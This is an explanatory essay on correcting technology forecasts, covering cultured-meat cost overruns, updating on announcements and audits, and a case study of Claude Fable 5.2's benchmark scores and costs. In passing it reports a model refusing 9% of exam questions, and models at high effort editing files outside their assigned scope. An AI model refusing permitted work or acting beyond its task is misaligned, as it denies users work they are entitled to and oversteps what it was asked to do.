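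In their equation, the share of the final cost that an estimate covers falls by about three percentage points for every tenth of the plant's cost spent on unproven technology. Suppose a plant using only proven technology was estimated at $100 million and ended up costing $125 million, so the estimate covered 80% of the final cost. If half the spending had gone on unproven technology, the estimate would have covered about 65%, and the plant would have cost about $154 million.

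New plants also produced less than their designers planned. For each processing step that was new to commercial use, output in the second half of the first year was lower by about ten percentage points of planned capacity.

Construction overruns and low output multiply each other's effect on the cost per kilogram. A model might put cultured meat at $10 a kilogram, half for the building and equipment and half for ingredients and other running costs. If the plant costs 54% more than planned and runs at 60% of capacity, the building and equipment share rises from $5 to about $12.80, and the total reaches nearly $18.

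The RAND study is only a rough guide for cultured meat, because the plants it covered didn't have to keep animal cells alive, and contamination may make a cell factory harder to run than a chemical plant. It has little to do with AI models, which developers can simply copy.

### How much should an announcement change a forecast?

Suppose similar cases suggest that a company has a 20% chance of reaching real cost parity within three years, and the company then announces that it has. The forecaster has to ask how often a company that had not reached parity would make the same announcement.

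If 20 of 100 such companies will succeed and 90% of those announce parity, that makes 18 announcements. If 60% of the 80 failures do too, perhaps by choosing a flattering unit, that makes another 48. Of the 66 companies that announce parity, 18 will succeed, so an announcement raises the chance of success only from 20% to 27%.

An independent audit would help much more. If auditors would confirm parity at 60% of the 20 successes and 10% of the 80 failures, they would confirm it at 12 successes and eight failures, so a company that passed would have a 60% chance of success.

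| What the forecaster learns | Of the 20 that will succeed | Of the 80 that will fail | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company announces parity | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| The company announces nothing | 2 | 32 | 6% |
| An audit confirms parity | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| An audit does not confirm it | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| An announcement and a confirming audit | 10.8 | 4.8 | 69% |

The last row assumes that, among companies with the same eventual outcome, those that make announcements are no more likely to pass an audit than those that don't. Silence here is evidence against success, because nearly all the successful companies would have made an announcement.

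The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how many times more likely a company that will succeed is to produce it than one that will fail. That ratio is 1.5 for the announcement and six for the audit. If lenient auditors confirmed 40% of the failures, the audit's ratio would fall to 1.5, and a pass would be no stronger evidence than the company's own announcement.

The percentages in this example are invented, but a forecaster could estimate real ones by counting how many of an industry's old announcements came from firms that later failed. Even a guess is useful, because to make one the forecaster has to imagine what a failing company would have published.

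### Why one discount fails for AI

Cultured meat and air taxi forecasts failed, but taking a fixed percentage off every claim about a new technology would have made forecasts of AI test scores less accurate. In 2021, Steinhardt commissioned four benchmark forecasts from forecasters who weren't trying to sell anything. Cutting each forecast by a quarter would have raised their average error from 13 percentage points to 25.

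It also makes little sense to discount a result that a company has already measured. If a model scores 74% on a test, a forecaster has no evidence for lowering that score to 55%, and has to look at the test conditions instead.

A fixed discount is more reasonable for company predictions about launches and workplaces, where optimism has been common. But it applies equally to modest and wild claims, so the record of similar predictions is still a better starting point. The table gives a separate correction for each kind of forecast and shows how much of it is judgement.

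| Forecast | Correction | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Best-case capability | Check the test conditions; don't push the date back automatically; allow for faster progress than expected | Data from several sets of AI forecasts, mostly about tests with clear answers |
| Dependable performance | For software tasks, add five to 11 months after models first succeed half the time; add more for open-ended work | Data for software; judgement for everything else |
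| Full cost | Add human checking and repairs; apply the steep yearly price falls only to computing | Data on prices and on experts checking AI's work; judgement about what a failure costs each employer |
| Actual use | Start from how often similar launch dates held, then allow time for permissions and retraining | Data for cultured meat and self-driving cars; judgement for AI |

The last row is the weakest, because nobody has a long record of dated predictions about AI in workplaces, and software can spread to willing users much faster than a factory product. A forecaster who applies the cultured meat record to an AI agent will probably predict too late a launch date. The same record may be a better guide to how long a hospital or a bank will take to rely on the agent, though nobody has tested that.

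### Claude Fable 5.2 and the last exam

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

The announcement opens with results from testing before the release, in which the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These results are strong evidence of what the models can do at their best, but much weaker evidence of how reliably they perform, because a reader would also need to know how many problems the models tried and how much the engineers helped.

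Anthropic also reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam when it could use tools. The exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, which Artificial Analysis describes as designed to be "Google-proof". *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), the paper that introduced it, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. The top score has risen by 66 percentage points in under two years, but other things changed besides the model.

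According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which came out ten weeks earlier, that model could search the web, run code and use up to a million tokens per question on the exam, and an older Claude model marked the answers. If Anthropic tested Fable 5.2 in the same way, the claim means that in Anthropic's own test, with web search and a large token budget, Fable 5.2 gave answers that another Claude model accepted on 74.2% of the questions.

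The 8% score came from a test without tools. Tools added 4.1 to 7 points for three recent Claude models, so Fable 5.2 would probably have scored 67% to 70% without them. Tools therefore account for at most about a tenth of the 66-point rise.

The exam also included only questions that leading models of the time had failed. This was a sensible way to build a hard test, but it lowered the first scores. Some of the early rise came from testing models that had not been used to choose the questions.

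The questions have also been in circulation for almost two years, so a model may have seen answers during training. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, it blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and another model checked the records for copied answers. Those steps prevent cheating during the test but can't remove what the model learned earlier. If Fable 5.2 had memorised 10% of the answers, it would have scored about 71% on the other questions, and if it had memorised 30%, it would have scored 63%. No plausible amount of memorisation would bring that score down to near 8%.

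Safeguards can also change the score. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5, an earlier model, scored 53% in an outside test and refused 9% of the questions. Anthropic's own figure without tools was 57.8%. Those refusals alone would lower 57.8% to about 53%, though the tests may have differed in other ways. On its own index, Artificial Analysis (2026) let an older model answer when Fable 5's safeguards blocked a question, which happened in about 8% of tasks. A score published under one model's name may therefore include another model's answers.

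The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on the exam, 17 points behind, but doesn't say whether the model used tools. Anthropic generally takes rivals' scores from their own reports, so the test conditions may differ. But if tools help GPT-6 Astra as much as they help Claude models, they would close less than half of the gap.

Most of the improvement remains after these corrections. A forecaster should treat the 74.2% figure as good evidence that AI can now answer most expert exam questions, and should not reduce it by much.

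### What does Fable 5.2 cost?

Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which IT之家 reports is 20% less than before. Anthropic says it produces text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, but that is the best case. Neither the price cut nor the speedup measures the time or cost of completing a job.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* measured time and cost with the model at its highest effort setting. An average task on the index took 44.1 minutes, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models, and cost $26.54. Over the whole index, Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens, nearly four times the median.

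The model read 28.3 billion tokens, more than 100 times as many as it wrote. Reading them would cost about $226,000 at the full price of $8 per million, but about $5,700 at the $0.20 price for text the model has already processed. Writing costs about $11,000 in both cases, at $40 per million. Someone who knows only the $8 and $40 prices can't predict a bill within a factor of ten, because it depends mostly on how much text the model can reuse.

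Paying more doesn't always buy a better result. FrontierCode tests models on software tasks based on changes that programmers made to open-source projects. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that the model scored 49.1% and cost $14.19 a task at the second-highest effort setting, but scored only 45.7% and cost $44.70 at the highest. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% in the comparison that IT之家 reports, so choosing the highest setting for Fable 5.2 would have cut its lead from 3.6 points to 0.2.

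Anthropic saw a similar decline with Fable 5.1 and attributed it to the model more often making small changes, at high effort, outside the files it was supposed to edit. The test counts any such change as a failure, even a helpful one. This may also explain the decline with Fable 5.2.

To estimate the full cost, suppose a programmer who costs $60 an hour would need four hours for one of these tasks, or $240. This estimate treats the 49.1% score as a pass rate, although it also reflects code quality. If the model tries first, and the programmer spends an hour checking its work and then redoes the 51% of tasks that fail, the expected cost per task is about $14 for the model, $60 for the check and $122 for the repairs. The total of $196 is 18% below the cost of the programmer working alone. If most failures are only stray edits that take half an hour to undo, the total falls to about $90. In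 both cases, repair time affects the total far more than the price cut does.

Evidence about dependable performance is mixed. Fable 5.2 fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, cites its large gain on the Remote Labor Index of freelance projects as proof that it can do work previously out of reach. He also notes that Opus 5.5 still leads on two tests where a judge rates finished office work, and that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most tasks. A forecaster should therefore expect Fable 5.2 to expand what is possible on the hardest jobs more than it changes everyday ones.

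### Write a question that someone else could settle

A forecast is hard to learn from unless a stranger could later judge whether it came true. "Fable 5.2 will transform software work" is too vague to judge. A usable forecasting question has a date, a threshold, a named source for the answer and a rule for ambiguous cases. The table gives one question for each kind of forecast, all to be settled by the end of 2027.

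| Forecast | Question |
|---|---|
| Best-case capability | Will Artificial Analysis report a score of 90% or more on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, for any public model? |
| Dependable performance | Will any public model score at least 97% on Humanity's First Exam when all 16 answers in a group must be right? |
| Full cost | Will a published study find that experts using AI, with checks and repairs counted, do GDPval's tasks for less than a third of the cost of experts working alone? |
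| Actual use | Will Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws show at least half of the reported flaws as fixed? |

The forecaster should also decide in advance what happens to the question if its source changes or disappears. Artificial Analysis has changed its index several times, and Anthropic could close its ledger. Cancelling the question is fairer than choosing a substitute after seeing the results.

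Each question then needs a probability, because a forecaster who writes that a product "could launch soon" can't learn anything from the outcome. A forecaster who gives 70% to ten different questions and sees four come true has learned that their forecasts are too high, and can check whether the misses were mostly about capability or about use.

### Evidence that should raise confidence

The most useful evidence is hard for a failing company to produce. An outside audit qualifies if the auditors choose what to examine and can publish a bad result, as the insurance institute could when it studied Waymo. An auditor who sees only the factory's best week, or needs the company's permission to publish, is closer to the lenient auditor in the updating example.

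Sales volume is better evidence than production capacity, especially when the company also discloses its price and costs. A start-up can sell a few tonnes at a loss to impress investors, as Eat Just's early sales in Singapore show, but it can't keep doing that with thousands of tonnes unless someone keeps funding the losses. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the number of finished tasks that customers accept, since tokens processed also rise when a model gives needlessly long answers.

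Published failure rates are valuable even when they look bad. If a company reports 40 failures in 1,000 attempts, buyers can estimate their own repair costs, which they can't do from 20 perfect results with no total number of attempts. The definition of a failure has to stay the same between reports, or the rate can drop without the product improving.

Repeat customers show that a product is still worth buying after the novelty wears off. Suppose two companies each persuade ten new restaurants a month to try their cultured chicken. After a year, both can announce that 120 restaurants have served it. If 80% of one company's customers reorder each month, about 47 restaurants are still buying from it. If only 20% of the other company's customers reorder, 12 or 13 are still buying.
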